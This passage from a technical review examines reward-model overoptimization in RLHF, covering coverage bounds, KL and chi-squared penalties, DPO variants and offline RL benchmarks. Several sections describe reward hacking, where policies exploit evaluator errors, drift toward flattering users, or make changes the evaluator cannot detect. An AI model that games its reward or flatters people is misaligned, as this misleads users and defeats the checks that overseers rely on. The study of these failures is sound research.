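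Their explanation starts from a simple model in which the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A response that appears in no comparison has an average expected reward, so a learner can do better than average only by choosing among the responses that do appear, of which there are at most 2M. If a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

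σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this limit.

Coverage explains the ceiling, but the model does not explain why true reward would decline. The best possible proxy in the model scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Under any policy that relies only on those comparisons, the average proxy score then equals the average true reward, so raising one raises the other. True reward can fall only if the proxy differs from this ideal, for example because a network generalizes badly. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, but not policy training or human preferences.

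Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using language models that judged which of two stories was better. Some judges gave a verdict directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with a gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak rating from the gold judge than those trained with the direct judges. In a separate test of one reasoning judge, training with a version that was 79.2 percent accurate on the fixed set produced a better policy than training with a later version that was 82.3 percent accurate.

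Average accuracy on a fixed set therefore did not predict which judge would remain reliable when a policy was optimized against it. The fixed set consisted of stories that people had posted on Reddit, so the policy's stories differed from those in the set from the start. In some runs, this difference mattered more as training continued. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a policy whose judge had received no training for the task had reached 542.

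Raychev and colleagues do not conclude that the shift caused the reversal, because they also trained the two kinds of judge differently. The gold judge also gave direct verdicts, and may have favored the same kinds of output as the direct judges. When another language model compared the best outputs, it chose those from policies trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to settle the matter. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from a policy trained with a direct judge began with the same line, a flaw that the gold judge evidently did not penalize much.

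### Retraining the reward model with weights

If coverage is the problem, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses resemble the new policy's should help. Ackermann and colleagues tested this weighting to correct the error that misspecification can leave under the new policy even with unlimited comparisons from the reference policy.

Their remedy multiplies the training loss for each comparison by the density ratios of its two responses, y₁ and y₂:

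w = [π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] × [π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]

On average, the weighted loss over the old comparisons equals the loss over comparisons of the new policy's responses. The researchers train the policy, retrain the reward model with these weights, and continue training the policy with the new reward model, all without new labels. In a two-dimensional test problem, standard training stopped improving early, while three rounds of this procedure came close to the best policy.

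They then applied it to language models, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table shows how often the gold model scored a language model's response higher than the dataset's reference response.

| Language model and task | Standard reinforcement learning | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
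| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. The gains for summaries are large. The procedure also worked when GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial language model, supplied the labels and judged the results.

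It is much less clear that the weights produced these gains. As in importance sampling, the weights can be enormous, so a handful of comparisons could dominate the training loss. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This removes almost all of the correction that the theory requires. A comparison that the new policy makes e^100 times as likely then counts only about 1.1 times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed.

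Win rates showed no trend as the weights grew stronger. In single runs with Pythia 1B, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent, against 64.4 percent for standard training. At a power of 0.03, the same comparison would count about 20 times as much. If the correction were responsible for the improvement, stronger weights might be expected to help more, at least until noise became a problem.

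The procedure also changes the KL penalty so that, after each round, it measures the policy's distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In another set of single runs, standard training won 59.6 percent of comparisons, and moving this reference point without retraining the reward model raised the figure to 67.5 percent. The full procedure reached 68.6 percent after two rounds and 71.7 percent after three. Moving the reference point alone achieved about two-thirds of the total gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2 to 3 points in the main experiment.

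The full procedure improved the gold score, even though moving the reference point lets the policy move further from the data. If poor coverage had been the main limit on the standard runs, this should have made the results worse. Weakening the original penalty also improved the gold score, though by less, so the standard runs had probably stopped short of the best distance. A cleaner test of the coverage explanation would compare the weighted reward model with one retrained in the same way but with all weights equal to 1.

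### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a practical way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles whose titles summarize their findings. Coste and others report that ensembles help mitigate overoptimization, and Eisenstein and others report that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

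Shared errors are one reason some overoptimization would remain. Suppose true quality has variance 1 and each reward model adds an error with variance 1. All quantities are normally distributed and independent, except that half of the error variance may come from a part common to all the models. The table shows the average gain in true quality from choosing the best of 1,000 responses by the ensemble's average score.

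| Number of reward models | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 2.65 |

A large enough ensemble achieves the same gain as choosing by true quality when its members' errors are independent, but closes less than half of the gap when they share errors. A penalty for disagreement would miss the shared part of the error, as with the ensemble of lines fitted to the dose records. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can also share errors caused by mistakes in the labels.

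### Errors that coverage does not explain

Mistakes in the labels can cause overoptimization even when the data cover the new policy very well. Suppose half of a model's responses flatter the user, and raters prefer these to the others 55 percent of the time, although they are no better or worse. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model scores flattering responses higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. If all responses are otherwise equal, best-of-10 returns a flattering one 99.9 percent of the time. The reward model's error is on responses that the reference policy already produces, and coverage remains good because none of them becomes more than about twice as likely as before.

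Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions could bias the reward model. Random differences between raters average out over many comparisons, but if long exposure to distressing material shifts many raters' judgments in the same direction, the reward model learns that shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. There is better evidence for a bias toward flattery. They cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

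Gold-model experiments cannot detect this problem because they treat the gold model's labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and what people want as another source of overoptimization that their experiment leaves out.

A reward model can also fail to measure some aspects of quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" that strong optimization pushes a policy toward changes that the evaluator does not detect. This can happen far from the training data, but also within that data if the evaluator ignores something that varies there.

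The size of the largest errors also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the score as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no improvement in true quality. For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is t⁻³ under the reference policy. A new policy that gives a probability of 0.00001 to responses scoring above a million gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

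Coverage still matters here. The new policy makes these responses 10¹³ times as likely, and its average density ratio is about 100 million. The KL divergence is tiny because it uses the logarithm of the ratio. Heavy tails therefore make a coverage failure hard to notice if KL divergence is the only measure of distance.

Selecting only responses with very high scores can also fail to improve quality. Kwa and colleagues show that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the average quality of the selected responses returns to the original average as the threshold rises. These conditions include that the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail. An extreme score then almost always comes from a very large error, and such errors are equally common among good and bad responses.

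However, they found little sign of heavy tails in practice. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from a language model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model, but its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it does not rule out larger errors elsewhere.

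They also prove that true quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They therefore suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment occurred because the errors depended on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for responses whose quality is more than 1 standard deviation from the mean and makes a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Its average error is zero at every level of quality.

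Selecting the responses that score at least 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces this to about 0.34, because most of the selected responses are mediocre ones whose scores are inflated by error. About 5 percent of responses pass the higher threshold, so none becomes more than about 19 times as likely as it was before selection. Quality therefore falls by more than half even though the policy produces only responses that the original distribution covers.

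Held-out comparisons can help distinguish these explanations. A test on the reference policy's own responses would reveal the large errors in this last example, but not errors on responses that the reference policy almost never writes. Even a test on the new policy's responses would not reveal a bias shared by all raters if the same raters supplied the test labels.

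## Does a KL penalty keep a language model within its data?

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response to a prompt once in a million tries. Training raises its probability to 1 percent and scales down all other responses evenly. The KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.08 nats, but the average density ratio under the new policy is about 101. If the reward model's score for this response is wrong by 1, the mistake adds one millionth to the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses and one hundredth to the mean squared error over the new policy's responses.

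Another policy with the same KL divergence raises the total probability of one set of responses from 50 to 70 percent. Its average density ratio is 1.16, and no response becomes more than 1.4 times as likely. The KL penalty is the same for both policies, although the first relies on a response that is almost certainly missing from the data.

### What each penalty limits

Suppose the reward model is badly wrong about a small set of responses and accurate about the rest. The table shows the largest share of a policy's output that can fall in that set under each of two limits. An average density ratio of 2 corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of 1.

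| Reference policy's share | Largest share with a KL divergence of 1 | Largest share with an average density ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

Making the mistakes 10,000 times rarer lowers the KL limit by a factor of less than four, but the chi-squared limit by more than a hundred. Improving a reward model's accuracy therefore adds much less protection under a KL limit than under a chi-squared limit.

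Huang, Zhan and colleagues base their alternative on the limit given earlier. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε under the reference policy, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error under a policy with average density ratio A is at most ε√A. An error proportional to the density ratio reaches this limit, so ε√A is the exact worst case for each policy.

Now suppose the learner maximizes the average score minus βA. The learned policy's overestimate is at most √A ε, while its penalty is βA. Their difference, √A ε − βA, is never more than ε²/(4β), whatever the value of A. The loss relative to a comparator with average density ratio A_cp is then at most

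√A_cp ε + βA_cp + ε²/(4β)

The learned policy's density ratio no longer appears, as in the argument for choosing by lower bound. With ε = 0.01, A_cp = 4 and β = 0.0025, the three terms are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. A KL penalty does not allow the same step, because √A can be large while the KL divergence is small. In the opening example, √A is about 10 and the KL divergence is about 0.08.

### A changed term in DPO

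Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log z(x, y) + a term that depends only on x

where z is the density ratio. The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry probability that y₁ beats y₂ becomes σ(β log z₁ − β log z₂). DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible under this formula.

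Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which replaces log z with z + log z. The added z comes from a chi-squared penalty. That penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, for which the formula no longer holds, so χPO keeps the KL penalty as well. It also clips the difference between the two responses' terms to the range that the true rewards allow.

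The change matters most for large density ratios. Under a KL penalty, the ratio grows exponentially with the reward, whereas under the combined penalty it eventually grows about linearly. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio is at most of order exp(R/β) under KL and 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. At R/β = 10, these expressions are about 22,000 and 11.

For a suitable β, χPO's loss relative to any chosen comparator satisfies

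J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √(A_cp log(|Π|/δ)/n)

where V limits the reward differences that the policies in the class Π can imply. This is a single-policy guarantee. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy wrote the compared responses, and that Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The factor e^(2R) arises because a response that nearly always wins reveals little about how much better it is. For R = 3, it is about 400.

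The best β depends on the comparator's average density ratio, A_cp, and on policies' returns, which the learner doesn't know. Huang, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose it from the data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for all comparators at once, but replaces √A_cp in the bound with A_cp. If A_cp is 100, this makes the bound ten times as large.

The stricter limit also has a drawback for long responses, because a density ratio of 11 over 200 tokens lets each token's probability rise by only 1.2 percent on average. If the reference policy writes an excellent response once in a million tries, a policy that always gives that response has an average density ratio of a million. With that policy as the comparator, the guarantee is of little use unless the reward model is extremely accurate.

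### Why no setting of β rescues DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues use an example with two equally common prompts to show that DPO cannot match this guarantee. In the version with 10,000 comparisons, the reference policy answers the first prompt with a safe response half the time and with each of two rare responses with probability 1 in 20,000. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. The learner must choose between two reward functions that disagree about which rare response is the good one. At least 6 percent of logs contain neither rare response, so the learner may choose the wrong function.

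For the second prompt, the reference policy gives a response worth about 0.038 half the time and responses worth nothing the rest of the time. The table shows the loss relative to a policy that always gives the safe response to the first prompt and the better response to the second, if the learner has chosen the wrong reward function.

| Method | β | Loss on first prompt | Loss on second prompt | Average loss |
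|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.344 | 0.012 | 0.178 |
| DPO | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| χPO | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| χPO | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| χPO | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

With a small β, DPO usually gives the worthless rare response to the first prompt. With a β large enough to prevent this, it barely distinguishes a response with reward 0.038 from one with reward 0 on the second prompt. At its best setting, DPO loses about 0.013, compared with 0.003 for χPO. In examples of this kind, DPO's loss shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

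At β = 0.05, DPO also lowers the probability of the safe response from 50 to 31 percent, although that is the best response in the log. Researchers have often seen DPO make both preferred and rejected responses less likely during training. This can be harmless if the model generalizes from mediocre responses to better ones that the log lacks, but here it generalizes to a worthless one.

### The summarization experiment

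Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The table shows averages over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
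| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much more robust to long training and weak penalties. However, its best result was within the margin of error of DPO's, and it still declined after four epochs at β = 0.05. The same β also stands for a stronger penalty in χPO, which adds a chi-squared term to the KL term, and its policies did stay closer to the reference policy. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show more clearly whether the type of penalty matters or only its strength.

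### Adding a supervised loss

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) keep the KL penalty and add a term that trains the model to imitate preferred responses. They illustrate the problem with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a dataset with a single comparison, in which the first beats the second. DPO's training loss is lowest when the second response has probability zero, no matter how the probability is split between the other two, so the policy could give the worthless third response half the time. The imitation term prevents this by favoring the first response.

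The imitation term follows from a form of pessimism. In theory, the learner chooses the policy that does best against an adversarial reward function, which fits the comparisons well but scores that policy low relative to a baseline policy. Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for this procedure, with suboptimality of order 1/√n. Searching for the policy first and the reward function second is impractical for language models, so they reverse the order, which reduces the problem to minimizing DPO's loss plus the imitation loss.

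The order can be reversed without changing the answer if the class of reward functions is convex-like. This means that for any weighted average of two functions in the class, the class contains a function that does at least as well on the training objective against every policy. Liu and colleagues point out that linear classes satisfy this condition, as does the class of all functions whose rate of change stays within a given limit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues object that neural networks generally don't satisfy it.

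The two-prompt example is also a counterexample for the imitation loss. Its class contains only two reward functions, and the imitation term is the same for both, so the term can't prevent the wrong choice. A convex class would also contain the average of the two functions, which assigns 0.5 to both rare responses and to the safe one. The adversary would prefer that function, and the policy would gain nothing by moving toward a rare response.

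The counterexample disproves a general guarantee, but it uses a class of only two functions. A large neural network is very different and may approximate many averages well. Liu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method's responses beat DPO's in 56 percent of comparisons for one model and 54 percent for the other. Each model was tested on 150 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so these results alone do not clearly show an improvement. The method also scored higher on two public benchmarks, in some cases only slightly.

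### When the reference policy did not write the data

A penalty based on distance from the reference policy measures coverage only if that policy generated the compared responses. Developers often use comparisons of other models' responses. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) gives an example of this problem with three possible responses. The initial model produces each equally often, but the log contains many records of the best response and only one of a poor response. If their rewards differ by 1, the poor response is still preferred to the best one 27 percent of the time.

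No policy can have a density ratio above 3 relative to this initial model, so even a chi-squared penalty cannot account for the log's sparse coverage of the poor response. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO loses more than 0.15 in at least about 10 percent of logs for any β, and that χPO does too for any β up to 1/3. This doesn't contradict χPO's guarantee, which assumes that the data came from the reference policy. They also describe the reverse problem, in which training on an unlucky comparison drives the model away from a good response that it already favored. Adding an imitation loss doesn't prevent this in their example.

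Their own method, POWER-DL, drops the comparison with the initial model from the training objective. It combines an imitation loss with a term that favors spreading probability over responses, and it reduces the influence of response pairs that are rarely compared in the log. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for response length, on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. All the models have 8 billion parameters.

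| Source of compared responses | Initial model | DPO | DPO with imitation | χPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, smaller dataset | 8.0% | 18.5% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 31.5% |
| Other models, larger dataset | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.1% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| Initial model, smaller dataset | 33.4% | 40.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Initial model, larger dataset | 33.4% | 44.2% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 49.0% |

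χPO did much worse than DPO on other models' responses and slightly better on the initial model's own, as its assumptions would suggest. But the initial models in the first two rows were also weaker, which could have contributed. In the last two rows, each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples, whereas χPO's theory assumes two independent samples. The evaluation also comes from the developers of the winning method. It does show that a better guarantee need not produce a better model when its assumptions fail.

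### Preferences without a single reward

Chi-squared penalties cannot provide a single-policy guarantee if preferences do not come from an underlying reward, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A common goal is then the minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct two problems in which the log covers such a policy with a maximum density ratio of at most 2. For any learner and any number of training comparisons, in at least one of the two problems some opponent beats the learned policy in at least 53 percent of comparisons on average.

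This is because whether a policy is a minimax winner depends on all its opponents. A log may contain plenty of data about a response without indicating how it fares against responses missing from the log. In the Bradley–Terry case, the learner only has to match the comparator's reward, so those other responses matter only if the learner chooses them. For general preferences, Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, which requires the log to cover a nearly best opponent for each policy. Under this condition, a version of χPO that repeatedly trains against its own earlier policies can succeed.

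### Why DPO needs wider coverage

Measuring the KL divergence requires responses from the new policy, which standard RLHF samples during training. DPO was derived from the same KL penalty, but its training loss uses only the logged responses. If the policy shifts probability to a response outside the log, no term in the loss penalizes that response directly.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this difference changes the coverage requirement. DPO needs every possible policy's density ratio to the reference policy to be at most some constant C, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Even with only a million possible responses, C would have to be at least a million. Without this condition, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, even though DPO is derived from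 an objective with a KL penalty.

For methods that sample from the current policy, it is enough to bound the density ratios of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues warn that this bound can still be very large, because density ratios can grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is limited. In the opening example, a policy within 0.08 nats of the reference has a maximum ratio of 10,000. Their proof shows why methods that sample can be safer than DPO, but it does not show that a KL penalty is safe in absolute terms.

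They also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which trains on DPO's loss and uses fresh, unlabeled samples to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference. On the Reddit summaries, HyPO had a lower KL divergence than DPO and a higher win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. The samples help control the policy's distance from the reference, but because they are unlabeled, they add no information about the quality of the new responses.

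### Faster learning under a KL-regularized objective

A separate line of research is more favorable to KL penalties. It treats the penalty as part of the goal and evaluates a policy by

J_β(π) = J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that, by this measure, single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning from a number of records proportional to 1/ε, where ε is now the allowed loss. Without regularization, the number needed is usually proportional to 1/ε².

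The improvement arises because the objective is nearly flat near its maximum. A small reward error changes the best policy only slightly, which lowers the objective very little. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally between two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.1. The best regularized policy gives the better response 73.1 percent of the time. If the learner estimates the difference as 0.08, its policy gives the better response 69.0 percent of the time.

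| Error in the reward difference | Loss in J_β | Loss in reward relative to always giving the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00042 | 0.0310 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.0289 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0269 |

Halving the error cuts the regularized loss by a factor of four but hardly changes the loss in reward, because most of that loss comes from the penalty.

The advantage disappears for someone who cares only about reward, because β then has to be small. The same 2025 paper proves that the required number of records is at least proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε². With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these are 1,000 and 10,000. But if the comparator has a KL divergence of 2, the penalty can reduce reward by up to 2β. Limiting this reduction to 0.01 requires β = 0.005, which raises 1/(βε) to 20,000 and makes 1/ε², still 10,000, the smaller number.

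Later results extend the fast rate but still include the KL penalty in the loss. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) assumes that the reference policy produced the log. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a 1/ε rate for the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses. The slower rate applies there too when the penalty is weak.

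Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, obtain the fast rate for Q-learning over H steps, even without pessimism. But without pessimism, their bound contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), which is about 10¹³ for five steps and β = 1. Adding pessimism removes this factor, so it may still greatly reduce the amount of data needed, even if it doesn't affect how that amount grows as ε shrinks.

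Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, identify another benefit of the regularized objective. If a policy's regularized value is close enough to the maximum, it also covers the best regularized policy well. Without regularization, two policies can have nearly equal returns but give entirely different responses. The bound on the average density ratio between the policies is

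1 + κ × (loss in J_β)/β

where κ grows roughly as exp(2R/β). At R/β = 1, κ is about 9, so the result is useful. At R/β = 10, it is about 500 million, and the bound is small only for a policy that is already almost exactly optimal.

### Pessimism when choosing a response

A chi-squared penalty can also replace best-of-N sampling, without changing the language model. InferenceTimePessimism, a method from Huang, Block and colleagues, draws responses from the reference policy and uses *rejection sampling*, which keeps or discards each response at random so that the kept ones follow a different distribution. The target distribution is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. Its density ratio to the reference policy is zero below a certain score and rises linearly above it, so a high score makes a response more likely to reach the user but doesn't guarantee it.

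In the earlier example where a few worthless responses get the top score, best-of-N's average true reward peaked at 0.94 and fell to 0.37 at N = 1,000. With a penalty of 0.0025 times the average density ratio, the chi-squared policy scores 0.95 and gives a worthless response about 2 percent of the time. It keeps about one response in 20, so 100 draws nearly always include one that it keeps. More draws move the output closer to this policy rather than toward the reward model's mistakes.

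Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the method achieves the best possible guarantee given the reward model's mean squared error and the comparator's average density ratio. InferenceTimePessimism did not lose accuracy on the grade-school math problems where best-of-N eventually did, and its reward-model score stopped rising at a level that depended on β. Users no longer need to stop at the right N, but they still have to choose β, and the best β again depends on how accurate the reward model is and how well the reference policy covers good responses.

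## How can the shift be limited, measured or covered with new data?

A developer can reduce the density ratio d^π/d^D by changing the policy or the data. Most offline algorithms change the policy's distribution, d^π, by keeping the policy near the logged actions or by lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. Collecting new data changes the dataset's distribution, d^D.

### Policy constraints, in-sample learning and value penalties

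BCQ and BEAR restrict which actions the policy can choose. BCQ trains a network to generate actions like those in the log, adjusts N generated actions, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Without the adjustment, no action would become more than N times as likely as it is under the network, as in best-of-N sampling. BEAR lets the policy choose actions with different frequencies than the behavior policy, as long as the behavior policy also takes those actions.

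TD3+BC instead adds an imitation term to the policy's objective. In the form used by Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, a policy μ that outputs one action per state minimizes the average over the log of

α(μ(s) − a)² − Q(s, μ(s))

where a is the logged action and α sets the strength of the constraint. Squared distance is only a rough substitute for a density ratio. In the clinic's log of 4 mg and 6 mg doses, the imitation term is smallest at 5 mg, a dose that no patient received. FQL, a newer method, compares the policy with a generative model of the logged actions, which can represent two separate doses.

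IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns values without ever evaluating an unlogged action, an approach known as in-sample learning. It fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of logged actions with a lopsided squared error:

|τ − 1[u < 0]| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The bracket equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, so a τ above 0.5 gives more weight to actions whose Q-value exceeds V(s). Suppose 10 percent of the logged actions in a state have value 1 and the rest have value 0. Then V is 0.1 for τ = 0.5, 0.5 for τ = 0.9 and 0.92 for τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. The target for Q is r + γV(s′). The policy then imitates the logged actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds V.

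Ni and colleagues describe BCQ, BEAR and IQL with the same idealized target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ that the log contains in s′

They prove that this amounts to assuming that any state-action pair outside the log earns the lowest possible reward forever. But within the log, the target treats an action with one record the same as one with a thousand, so it doesn't protect against a single record that looks good by chance.

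CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) changes the values themselves. To the usual squared error it adds a penalty, averaged over logged states:

α(log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼log}[Q(s, a)])

The first term is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so training lowers whichever actions look best and raises the logged ones. In a one-step problem with a separate estimate for each action, and with the squared error halved, the solution satisfies

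Q(a) = R̂(a) − α(p(a)/d^D(a) − 1)

where R̂(a) is the average logged reward and p(a) is proportional to exp Q(a). The penalty is therefore α times the density ratio of the policy p, minus 1. Its average under p is α times the chi-squared divergence, the quantity that χPO penalizes for language models. An unlogged action has no reward average to hold its value up, so its value falls without limit.

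### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

These methods all compare actions within a logged state, and small differences can compound over an episode. Suppose the corridor has 100 states. The behavior policy goes forward with probability 0.9 and the new policy with probability 0.99, so no action ratio exceeds 1.1. The behavior policy takes the hundredth forward step in about one episode in 38,000, while the new policy takes it in 37 percent of episodes. The density ratio at that step is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Over the 1,000 steps of a typical simulated-robot episode, even an action ratio of 1.01 can compound to about 21,000.

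A log of 10,000 episodes would probably not contain the hundredth step. An imitation term averages over logged states, so it gives the policy no guidance in states missing from the log. CQL's penalty and IQL's value estimates have the same limitation. Action ratios do not always compound this way, but limiting them cannot rule it out.

### Current benchmark scores

*In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares these methods on the D4RL benchmark. The table gives some of its results.

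| Robot and log | Imitation | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium and expert data | 107.5 | 109.2 | 109.8 | 98.7 |
| Walker2d, mixed data | 26.0 | 41.5 | 61.0 | 77.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 52.5 | 78.2 | 98.5 | 105.4 |
| Hopper, mixed data | 18.1 | 59.4 | 82.4 | 95.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium data | 42.6 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 44.4 |

Imitation did well on one of the logs with expert data and badly on the mixed logs, where CQL and IQL were clearly ahead of TD3+BC. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar order on its own tasks at default settings, but suggests that tuning would help TD3+BC. Small differences in such tables mean little, because the same method can score very differently in different papers. For HalfCheetah with medium and expert data, CQL scores 62.4 in the 2025 comparison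 and 95.0 in Ni and colleagues' results.

OGBench is a newer and harder benchmark of mazes, object manipulation and puzzles. Chung and colleagues report average success rates on 50 standard tasks, 25 tasks with noisy or very poor logs, and 25 tasks that take many more steps.

| Method | Standard tasks | Noisy logs | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 4% | – | – |
| MOBILE | 10% | – | – |
| IQL | 23% | – | – |
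| FQL | 44% | – | – |
| ReBRAC, retuned | 35% | 23% | 5% |
| DTD(λ) | 52% | 23% | 13% |
| UHM | 55% | 39% | 22% |

ReBRAC refines TD3+BC. According to *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025), it adds a similar penalty to the value targets and uses larger networks, larger batches and layer normalization. The last three methods in the table train the policy with the TD3+BC objective but learn values differently. ReBRAC uses one-step targets, DTD(λ) sums rewards over many steps of logged episodes, and UHM, the paper's own method, predicts the state many steps ahead under the current policy.

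Better value learning raised success from 35 to 55 percent with the same kind of policy constraint. DTD(λ) lost its advantage over ReBRAC on the noisy logs, probably because its multi-step targets follow the logged behavior, which was poor in those logs. Even UHM solved only about a fifth of the long tasks.

Chung, Lee and Oh also varied how often UHM's training replaced the policy's next action with the logged one. The average success rate on a set of representative tasks was 63 percent with no replacement, 66 percent with 30 percent replacement and 59 percent with full replacement. One large maze needed full replacement, while some manipulation tasks did better with little replacement.

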